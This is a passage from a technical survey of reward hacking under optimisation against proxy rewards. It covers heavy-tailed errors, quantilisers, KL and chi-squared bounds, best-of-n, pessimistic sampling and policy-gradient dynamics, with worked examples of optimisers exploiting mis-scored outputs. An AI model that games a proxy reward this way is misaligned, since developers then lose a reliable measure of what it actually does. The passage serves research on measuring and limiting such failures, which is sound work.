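With c = 0, a = 1 and b = s², the multiplier is 1/(1 + s²), as before. The multiplier is negative if c is below −a. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy reward comes with a quarter of a unit less true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the true reward varies more than the error.

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. They prove this only for jointly normal variables, where the average true reward is linear in the proxy reward. Such a proxy is either helpful at every score or harmful at every score, so the model can't produce a curve that rises and then falls. A designer could tell from a modest sample whether the proxy is helpful or harmful. At the railway junction, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the error has the lightest possible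 tail, but the true reward still falls to zero.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a more accurate proxy does worse. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the error had standard deviation 2 everywhere, responses with a proxy reward of 8 would have an average true reward of 1.6, and the average would keep growing with the proxy reward. In their example, the average at 8 is only about 0.48, because responses with a true reward of 8 are far rarer than ordinary responses that reach the same score through a very large error.

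The paper gives the limit of the true reward in this example as 0, but it should be 1, because among the ordinary responses, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given proxy score. The paper's point still holds, since the gain in true reward has a ceiling that it wouldn't have with independent errors.

If the worst responses have the heaviest-tailed errors, selecting on the proxy can be worse than not selecting at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the true reward can't go below 0 and large errors are most likely when it is close to 0. As the cut-off rises, the average true reward of the responses kept falls to 0. They report that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is true at a given cut-off, but the same cut-off keeps a much smaller fraction of responses when the tail is lighter. Once selection is strict enough, their formulas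 give an average true reward roughly equal to the fraction of responses kept, however heavy the tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and construct a proxy that, when optimised, drives the true reward to minus infinity. At every level of true reward, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so checking the proxy's bias and typical accuracy at each level would not reveal the problem. The levels differ only in the tail of the error, which is slightly heavier where the true reward is lower. The error's density falls roughly as x^(−5) for responses with a true reward of 0 and as x^(−4.1) for those with a true reward of −9. Selecting for the highest proxy scores therefore gradually picks out the responses with the heaviest error tails, which are the worst ones.

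Dependence may also explain an apparent conflict between theory and experiment. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that strong optimisation against small reward models eventually lowers the reward those models were used to approximate. That shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of that reward, and Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested light tails. Kwa and colleagues think that whatever earns a response an undeserved score probably also tends to make it worse. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that their search missed heavy tails.

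### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal in the Pythia test and for the Llama-written text. An outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

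Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama was very unlikely to write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would all score more than 4.6 standard deviations above average if rewards are normally distributed. The search therefore found no way to get high proxy reward with little KL divergence, although it covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

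Later work mostly agrees that rewards are light-tailed for text that models ordinarily produce. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats the rewards for a given prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions and presents evidence that this is reasonable. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found heavier tails when training exploited a reward model's weaknesses. A measurement made before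 training may therefore not describe the rewards the trained policy earns.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy tail" in a different sense, so their results don't contradict the others. They estimated tails from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of a few responses having enormous scores.

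Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated a tail index for toxicity scores, where a value above zero indicates a heavy tail. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The index also depended on the scale of the scores. When Zhou treated them as probabilities, it was between 0.91 and 1.21 for four language models, even though scores that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy upper tail. After conversion to log-odds, it was between −0.18 and 0.

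Converting a proxy's scores to log-odds preserves their ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response on either scale, and the apparent heaviness of the tail can't by itself determine the result. Scale does matter with a KL penalty, because training balances the size of the reward against the policy's divergence in nats. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order but made the tail much heavier. They measured the outcome with a *gold reward*, a separate scoring model that stands in for the true reward. As training with a KL penalty moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell sharply. Raising the scores to these powers also made high scores much larger relative to the penalty, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tail.

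All these studies measure the tail of the proxy reward, whereas the theorems about cut-offs concern the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed proxy as strong evidence of light-tailed error, because it would be unusual for heavy tails in the true reward and the error to cancel out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a way they could. A response might earn an ordinary proxy score of 1 but do so much damage that its true reward is −1,000, which makes its error 1,001. If rare responses can be this disastrous, the error has a heavy tail even when the scores are light-tailed, so the distribution of scores won't reveal it.

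### Finite strings and heavy tails

A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many strings, so their rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that the distribution of these rewards therefore can't be strictly heavy-tailed. They count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Bounding the reward is a sensible convention, but it changes what the theorems imply. If no response can score above 100, a policy that uses high-scoring responses one time in a million can gain only about 0.0001 from them. A large gain in proxy reward then requires a KL divergence that can't be made arbitrarily small.

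Capping the error can reverse the limit. Suppose responses are again worth 0 or 1 and the error follows the power law, but no error can exceed 50. At a proxy reward of 49, the average true reward is 0.11, almost back to the starting level. Above 50 it is 1, because a response worth 0 can't score that highly. Whether extreme selection is useless or perfect therefore depends on whether the maximum error or the cut-off grows first. But only about one response in 18 million scores above 50, so for searches over fewer responses than that, the heavy-tailed model predicts better, even though its limit is wrong.

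## How much harm can a limited amount of optimisation do?

If an optimiser can move only a limited distance from the reference policy, the harm that the proxy's errors can do is bounded. Three common ways of measuring that distance give three different bounds, all of which hold even when the proxy is as misspecified as in the limit results. The limit results cover only the perfect optimiser, whereas these bounds give a maximum harm for each distance. All three become useless as the distance grows.

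In what follows, p is the reference policy and π is the optimised policy. The bounds don't apply if π produces responses that p never produces, because p's behaviour doesn't limit how bad those responses might be.

### Capping the probability of each option

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, a system that chooses at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's options instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them.

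A 0.1-quantiliser ranks the options by proxy reward and picks from the top 10%, so no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before. In general, π(x) ≤ p(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm that the proxy misses, and c is never negative, then

E_π[c] = Σ π(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x)·c(x) = E_p[c]/q

If the reference policy does an average of $1 of unnoticed damage per decision, a 0.1-quantiliser does at most $10 on average and a 0.01-quantiliser at most $100. These bounds hold however heavy-tailed the damage is, as long as its average under the reference policy is finite.

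The bound applies even to Cross and colleagues' spiked proxies. In the earlier example, the spike covered one state in 10,000 and a perfect optimiser always ended up in it. A 0.1-quantiliser ends up there with probability at most 1 in 1,000 and gets an average true reward of about 0.95, while a 0.0001-quantiliser ends up there every time.

At the railway junction, the chance of a crash rises as q falls, and equals 0.01/q until it reaches 1. The expected true value peaks at 0.87 when q is 0.34, and it falls below the reference policy's 0.66 once q is less than about 0.04.

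Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy reward. The harm might all come from a single option, so a guarantee that covers every possible harm has to cap each option's probability separately. The quantiliser gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows.

The guarantee depends on c never being negative, meaning the proxy may overvalue an option but not undervalue it. Suppose half of a person's usual actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half have hidden costs of 1,000. The average is zero, so the behaviour seems harmless, but a 0.5-quantiliser could select only the costly half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to cases where hidden benefits are at most c₀. If the hidden part of the reward averages at least −k under the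 reference policy, it averages at least −k/q − c₀·(1/q − 1) under the quantiliser. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only copying the reference policy has any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three games. In all three, a reinforcement-learning agent got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilisers got a higher true reward. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, a hopping task. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theorem's condition. These results are weak evidence about quantilisation itself, because each method had only five runs and the networks only approximated quantilisers.

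MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantiliser that makes ten separate decisions can make a particular sequence of choices 10 billion times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This matters when harm comes from a combination of individually harmless steps. Quantilising once, over complete plans, limits the factor to ten.

The cap limits benefits in the same way. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser solves it at most once in 100,000.

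### Limiting the average movement

Training with a KL penalty doesn't cap individual responses, so developers need a bound on average movement instead. One such measure is the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π‖p) = Σ (π(x) − p(x))² / p(x)

Let X be the proxy's error. The change in its average is the sum of (π(x) − p(x))·X(x), and subtracting the error's original mean from X doesn't alter that sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

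E_π[X] − E_p[X] ≤ √( χ²(π‖p) · Var_p(X) )

If the error has a standard deviation of 1, optimisation within a chi-squared budget of 9 can raise the error's average by at most 3. This bound holds whenever the error's variance is finite, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors.

The bound for KL divergence needs a stronger assumption. An error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale s if, for every t, the average of exp(t·(X − E_p[X])) under p is at most exp(t²s²/2). In other words, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The identity behind the Boltzmann formula implies that, for any positive t,

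t · (E_π[X] − E_p[X]) ≤ KL(π‖p) + t²s²/2

With a KL budget of K, dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/s, gives

E_π[X] − E_p[X] ≤ s·√(2K)

If s is 1, the average error can rise by at most 2 with a budget of 2 nats, and by at most 4 with a budget of 8 nats. A Boltzmann optimiser that maximises a normally distributed error reaches this limit exactly.

The next table shows the worst case, in which the proxy is all error and a quantiliser keeps only the top scores. Both error distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law one is the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom used earlier, rescaled to that standard deviation.

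| Fraction kept | Average normal error | Average power-law error | KL bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 4.04 | 3.03 | 9.95 |
| 1 in a million | 4.95 | 89.5 | 5.26 | 1,000 |

For the normal error, the KL bound is close to the actual error, while the chi-squared bound is far too high. The KL bound doesn't apply to the power-law error, which isn't sub-Gaussian. At one in a million, the average power-law error is 17 times the KL figure. Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy tails is the extreme case of this failure.

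A bounded error is always sub-Gaussian, but its sub-Gaussian scale s can be much larger than its standard deviation. Suppose a crash has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and the proxy overvalues it by 1 and is otherwise correct. The error's standard deviation is 0.001, but the smallest valid s is about 0.19. A KL budget of 2.30 nats can raise the chance of a crash to 20%. A chi-squared budget of 9, which never allows more than 2.30 nats of KL divergence, limits it to about 0.3%. A chi-squared budget is therefore much safer than a KL budget when errors are rare and serious.

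### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* turns the chi-squared bound into a guarantee about the true reward. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising an r-correlated proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does. Maximising the negative of the true reward is also harmful, but it doesn't count because nobody would have considered that a reasonable proxy.

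Let G be the gain in proxy reward and T the gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The theorem is

T ≥ ( G − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r

We can prove this by standardising both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r², so the chi-squared bound limits how much of the proxy's gain can come from it. The rest of the gain must come from the true reward.

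The divergence here is between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which are Skalse and colleagues' visit counts rescaled to add up to one. Comparing only the actions isn't enough when earlier decisions affect later ones. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures.

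Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. This gives

T ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Their bound is never weaker than the original. Both bounds turn negative at the same point, so the guarantee of improvement ends there under either one.

The junction shows how good these bounds can be. The correlation there is 0.89. The table gives changes in expected true value under the Boltzmann optimiser.

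| Pressure k | χ² | *Correlated Proxies* bound | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | +0.094 | +0.118 | +0.134 |
| 9 | 1.3 | +0.111 | +0.130 | +0.156 |
| 20 | 4.2 | +0.059 | +0.061 | +0.075 |
| 25 | 7.8 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| 50 | 66 | −0.533 | −0.496 | −0.496 |

An engineer who knew only the correlation, the standard deviations and the divergence could have stopped optimising close to the best point without knowing which state was wrongly scored. But the correlation is hard to estimate. About three in five samples of 50 outputs from this reference policy contain no crash, and in those samples the proxy matches the true value perfectly, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty disappears.

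The bounds can also be too conservative. For any r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the original bound is never positive. A designer who insisted on a guarantee would have to give up that improvement.

In the paper's experiments, chi-squared penalties on occupancy measures usually did as well as or better than KL penalties. In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy earned a median true reward of −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400. The best chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. The two penalties differed less in the chatbot experiment, where a larger reward model served as the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, unpenalised training 9.16,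 the best KL penalty 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94.

These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't normally identify. Liu and colleagues instead choose r by worst-case performance, getting values from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for diabetes care. They acknowledge having no principled way to set r. They also found that policies trained with the original method sometimes visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, where the theorem gives no protection. The network that estimates the divergence hadn't been trained enough, and training it more greatly reduced these visits.

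### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but the number of draws limits how far it can move from the reference policy. The chance that a response appears among n draws is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. Taylor's bound therefore applies with 1/q = n, so a best-of-10 policy's expected harm is at most ten times the reference policy's.

The KL divergence is smaller than this suggests. Let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below the winner. All n draws score at or below that level with probability uⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·u^(n − 1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

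KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. (If responses can repeat or tie, this formula gives an upper limit.) Without repeats or ties, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.3 for n = 10 and 499 for n = 1,000. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 therefore adds only 4.5 nats of KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by more than a hundred.

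If the proxy is pure standard normal noise, the highest-scoring of n samples has an average error of 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The KL bound limits these averages to 1.67 and 3.44. At the junction, the true value peaks at 0.83 when n is 6 and falls below its starting value when n reaches 31.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse when drawing more responses starts to do harm. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε², its mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. They then compare the chosen response with what some better policy π* would produce. The difficulty of competing with π* depends on *coverage*:

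C = E_π*[ π*(x)/p(x) ] = 1 + χ²(π*‖p)

C is an average ratio, unlike the coverage factor in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, which is the largest ratio. A high C means the reference policy rarely produces the responses π* favours, so competing with π* is harder.

For rewards between 0 and R, and for n large enough relative to C, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

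R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + ε·√n

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those from π*. The second term rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the responses it chooses can be up to n·ε². The square root of this bound is ε·√n.

Suppose R is 1, ε is 0.01 and C is 16. The figures below set the unknown constants to 1, so only the shape is meaningful.

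| Responses drawn | First term | Second term | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The bound is lowest at about 600 draws. By 10,000 draws it is useless, because it no longer rules out the maximum possible loss of 1. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret itself grows roughly as ε·√n, so performance can fall as n increases. The rising upper bound alone wouldn't prove this. The best n depends on C and ε, which vary between prompts and which the developer usually doesn't know.

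They also show that best-of-n can fall short of what is possible even when n is well chosen. No method that relies on the same reward model can guarantee a regret below about a quarter of ε·√C, which is 0.01 in this example. In the worst case, best-of-n's regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), more slowly than this lower limit. Best-of-n does better when no response is much more likely under π* than under the reference policy.

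### Pessimism

Best-of-n uses n both to search for good responses and to control how far the policy moves. Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the two. It aims for the policy

π(x) = p(x) · max(0, (g(x) − λ)/β)

where g is the proxy reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximises the expected proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The method is pessimistic because it avoids relying heavily on rare responses, whose scores are the least certain. A response's probability grows only linearly with its score above λ, whereas the Boltzmann formula makes it grow exponentially.

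The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n responses, score them and find the λ that makes the weights, max(0, (g − λ)/β), average to one.
2. Draw another n responses and consider each in turn, accepting it with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if none is accepted.

Drawing more responses makes the output a better approximation of the same policy without pushing that policy further from the reference, so β now measures optimisation pressure. With the best choice, β = ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times ε·√C, which matches the lower bound except for the constant. If performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall somewhat as n grows, but it can't fall below that level.

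The outcome still depends on β. At the junction, the target policy's expected true value peaks at 0.86 when β is about 0.07. When β is 0.001 or less, the policy always causes the crash, so finite optimisation pressure can do as much harm as perfect optimisation.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 responses per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the small reward model OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the larger reward model ARMO-RM, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for pessimism. On the harder MATH problems, the gains with ARMO-RM were 21.7% for best-of-n and 26.7% for pessimism, each with an uncertainty of about 4 points. The comparison favours pessimism because it uses the best β for pessimism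 but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. Pessimism helps most clearly when the reward model is poor, and many of the other differences aren't statistically significant.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) found that a simpler change to best-of-n can also stop pressure from growing with n. The method adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score before choosing the winner, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As n grows, the result approaches the Boltzmann policy with k = 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the noise. If the reward model's error is normally distributed and σ is well chosen, the regret again matches the lower limit up to a constant. Without an assumption like this about the error, a KL penalty can fail to match that limit however the developer sets it.

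The number of samples needed may be a bigger obstacle. The theorem requires n to grow exponentially with (R + ε)/σ. With the values used above, the best σ is 0.0025. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem then requires more than 10¹⁷⁵ samples, while the chi-squared method needs several hundred. A larger σ needs far fewer samples but makes less use of the reward model.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative in practice because it penalises every unusual response, including good ones (Block also co-wrote the earlier paper). They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar to the reward model, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the response's score before applying best-of-n.

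They compared the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the best n with the percentage at n = 512:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty nearly eliminates the decline on GSM8K, where the network was trained. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so part of the improvement may come from relying less on a poor reward model. The method also does not itself limit how far the policy moves. Its theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear model, and a larger search could still find a response that looks familiar but has an undeservedly high score.

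## Does the route the optimiser takes matter?

A bound on how far a policy can move covers every policy within that distance, including many that no training run would reach. To predict where a run will end up, we also need to know the path it takes. Training on two proxies with the same highest-scoring policy can lead to very different results, and a run can stop long before it reaches a harmful policy that a perfect optimiser would choose immediately.

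### Policies as points in a polygon

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe each policy by its visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are deterministic policies. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions, so with two states and two actions it is a polygon.

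Because expected reward is linear in the visit counts, each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its visit counts lie in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree (after removing any part of a reward that affects all policies equally). If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Steepest ascent moves in whichever available direction raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the proxy's own direction, and the true reward rises too if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may start to fall.

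For example, suppose the polygon is a fenced field with corners at (−2, −2), (4, −2), (4, 3) and (−2, 0), where the first number is distance east and the second is distance north. The proxy reward is distance north. The true reward is distance north minus distance east, so it points north-west, at 45 degrees to the proxy.

| Stage | Position | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
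| Reaches the northern fence | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the north-east corner | (4, 3) | 3 | −1 |

The northern fence is slanted, so after (0, 1) each further unit north requires going two units east. If the true reward were distance north minus only a quarter of distance east, its angle to the proxy would be 14 degrees, and the true reward would keep rising along the fence, from 1 to 2. If a larger penalty for distance east pushed the angle above about 27 degrees, the angle between north and a line perpendicular to the fence, the true reward would fall along the fence instead.

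In a larger polytope, the path can turn at many faces, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to fall.

They looked for such falls in small grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The falls were usually small. In follow-up tests on random environments, the average fall, counting cases with no fall, was at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Proxies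 further from the true reward tended to produce larger and earlier falls, but the number of states made no significant difference. Since the rewards were random, the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often proxies that people design will fail.

### Stopping at the turn

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. For a step from one policy to another, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance between the two points. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within the angle θ would fall during that step if and only if

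proxy gain / distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's vector

Under this rule, the optimiser stops before the first step that satisfies the inequality. In the field, the proxy's vector has length 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1 on the way north and 0.45 along the fence. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so the optimiser stops at the fence, where the true reward is highest on the path. If θ is 14 degrees, the threshold is 0.24, so it continues to the corner.

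If θ is an upper limit on the angle, the true reward can't fall before the optimiser stops. With steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. But if the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

The rule sacrifices a lot of true reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. A true reward of distance north *plus* distance east is also 45 degrees from the proxy. It would rise from 1 to 7 along the fence, and the rule would forgo that entire increase. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in random environments to 44% in the cliff task. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss there. The rule was also given the actual angle, which a designer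 wouldn't normally know.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent. Their main experiments don't test this, because the researchers calculated the ideal policy at each of 27 levels of optimisation pressure instead of training an agent step by step.

### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Developers usually train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which follow a different path. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse an idealised version with one prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The model gives each output a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where changing one output's logit doesn't affect the others, each logit changes at the rate

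π(y) × (g(y) − average proxy reward)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and g(y) is its proxy reward. Because of the first factor, a common output that scores slightly above average can gain faster than a rare output that scores far above it.

Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a best output that has a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and bad ones with −1. Suppose there is one bad output, and the starting probabilities are 0.01 for the best output, 0.93 for the mediocre one and 0.06 for the bad one. Training on the true reward first shifts probability to the mediocre output from both of the others, and the best output's probability drops to about 0.0013. By then, nearly every sample is the mediocre output, so the average reward is close to 0.8 and the gradient almost vanishes. The best output eventually becomes dominant, but very slowly.

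Now suppose that the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. Training then moves straight to the best output. Solving the equations for this example gives these approximate times until the best output has a probability of 0.9, in units of idealised training time:

| Starting probability of best output | Mediocre output scored correctly, 0.8 | Mediocre output scored wrongly, −1 |
|---|---|---|
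| 1 in 100 | 4,300 | 34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 420,000 | 280 |

Shang and colleagues' main theorem is that this gap can be made as large as we like by making the best output rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is p, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training on the wrong reward takes at most a constant times 1/p. With these rewards, the proof requires p to be below about one in a million, but the table shows a severe delay even at one in a hundred.

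A perfect optimiser would choose the best output under either reward. The Boltzmann optimiser would also choose it in the limit of high optimisation pressure, and the probability of that output never falls as the pressure rises. Steepest ascent would also raise this probability from the start. Only the policy gradient lowers it first, so neither idealised path, Boltzmann or steepest ascent, is a reliable guide to how long training takes or what a run of ordinary length will produce.

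### Errors that harm, help or don't matter

The same analysis shows that a proxy can do harm without reward hacking. If a common bad output gets a middling score, training can stall on it even though the best output scores highest.

Other errors make little difference. An output that scores below the policy's initial average will generally lose probability, so how low it scores rarely matters unless it is the best output. Errors on outputs that are very unlikely at the start also have little effect if the run is short enough. Shang and colleagues prove this even for exact gradients, which include every output, however rare. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. In the simplest case, to keep an error of size 1 from changing the policy's probabilities by more than 1%, the output's starting probability must be below about one in a million for one unit of training time,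 and one in 24 billion for two. The fastest run in the table takes 34 units.

These results depend on how outputs are related, so a reward error that helps one model could hurt another. In a real model, training on one output changes the probabilities of others. If raising the mediocre output's logit lowers the best one's, the delay gets longer and may become permanent. If the two outputs are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one also raises the best one's logit, and marking the mediocre one down can prevent training from ever reaching the best.

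Shang and colleagues tested the theory in practice by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the gold reward. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a preferred response above rejected ones. The researchers changed this measure to ignore mistakes where all the rejected responses scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted improvement in gold reward better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. The categories therefore improve on counting every error equally, but they leave most of the variation between reward models unexplained.

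A second experiment is closer to the theorem. The language model Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two extra instructions in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. The same responses score highest under both rewards. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

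Partial credit is still sometimes the better choice. For some unequal pairs, the model learned both instructions quickly with half points, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. A model that almost never gets everything right has almost nothing to learn from under an all-or-nothing reward.

### Hacks that exist but go undiscovered

Stalling can also protect against a bad proxy. In the three-output example, the proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, and the top-scoring output starts with a probability of 1%. If that output is really a hack with a true reward of −1, the policy still follows the same path, because the proxy rewards haven't changed. The true reward rises from 0.67 to about 0.80 and stays there for most of the run. The hack's probability doesn't get back above 1% until about time 4,000, and soon afterwards the true reward collapses towards −1. An engineer who stopped training at time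 1,000 would have a good policy but no warning of the hack, which would be rarer than at the start.

Wahi separates the policies a method can represent from those a particular search finds. If one class of policies contains another, the largest possible overestimate of the true reward in the larger class must be at least as big as in the smaller one. But a search through the larger class may miss the policy with the largest overestimate, while a more focused search through the smaller class finds one whose reward is overestimated nearly as much.

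An example with five outputs shows how much the method and the location of the error matter. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. Proxies A and B each have a worst error of 0.9, A's on an output with a starting probability of 0.005 and B's on one with a starting probability of 0.5. The restricted method, a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed feature and by a limited amount.

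| Method | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann optimiser, k = 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted method | 0.60 | 0.04 |

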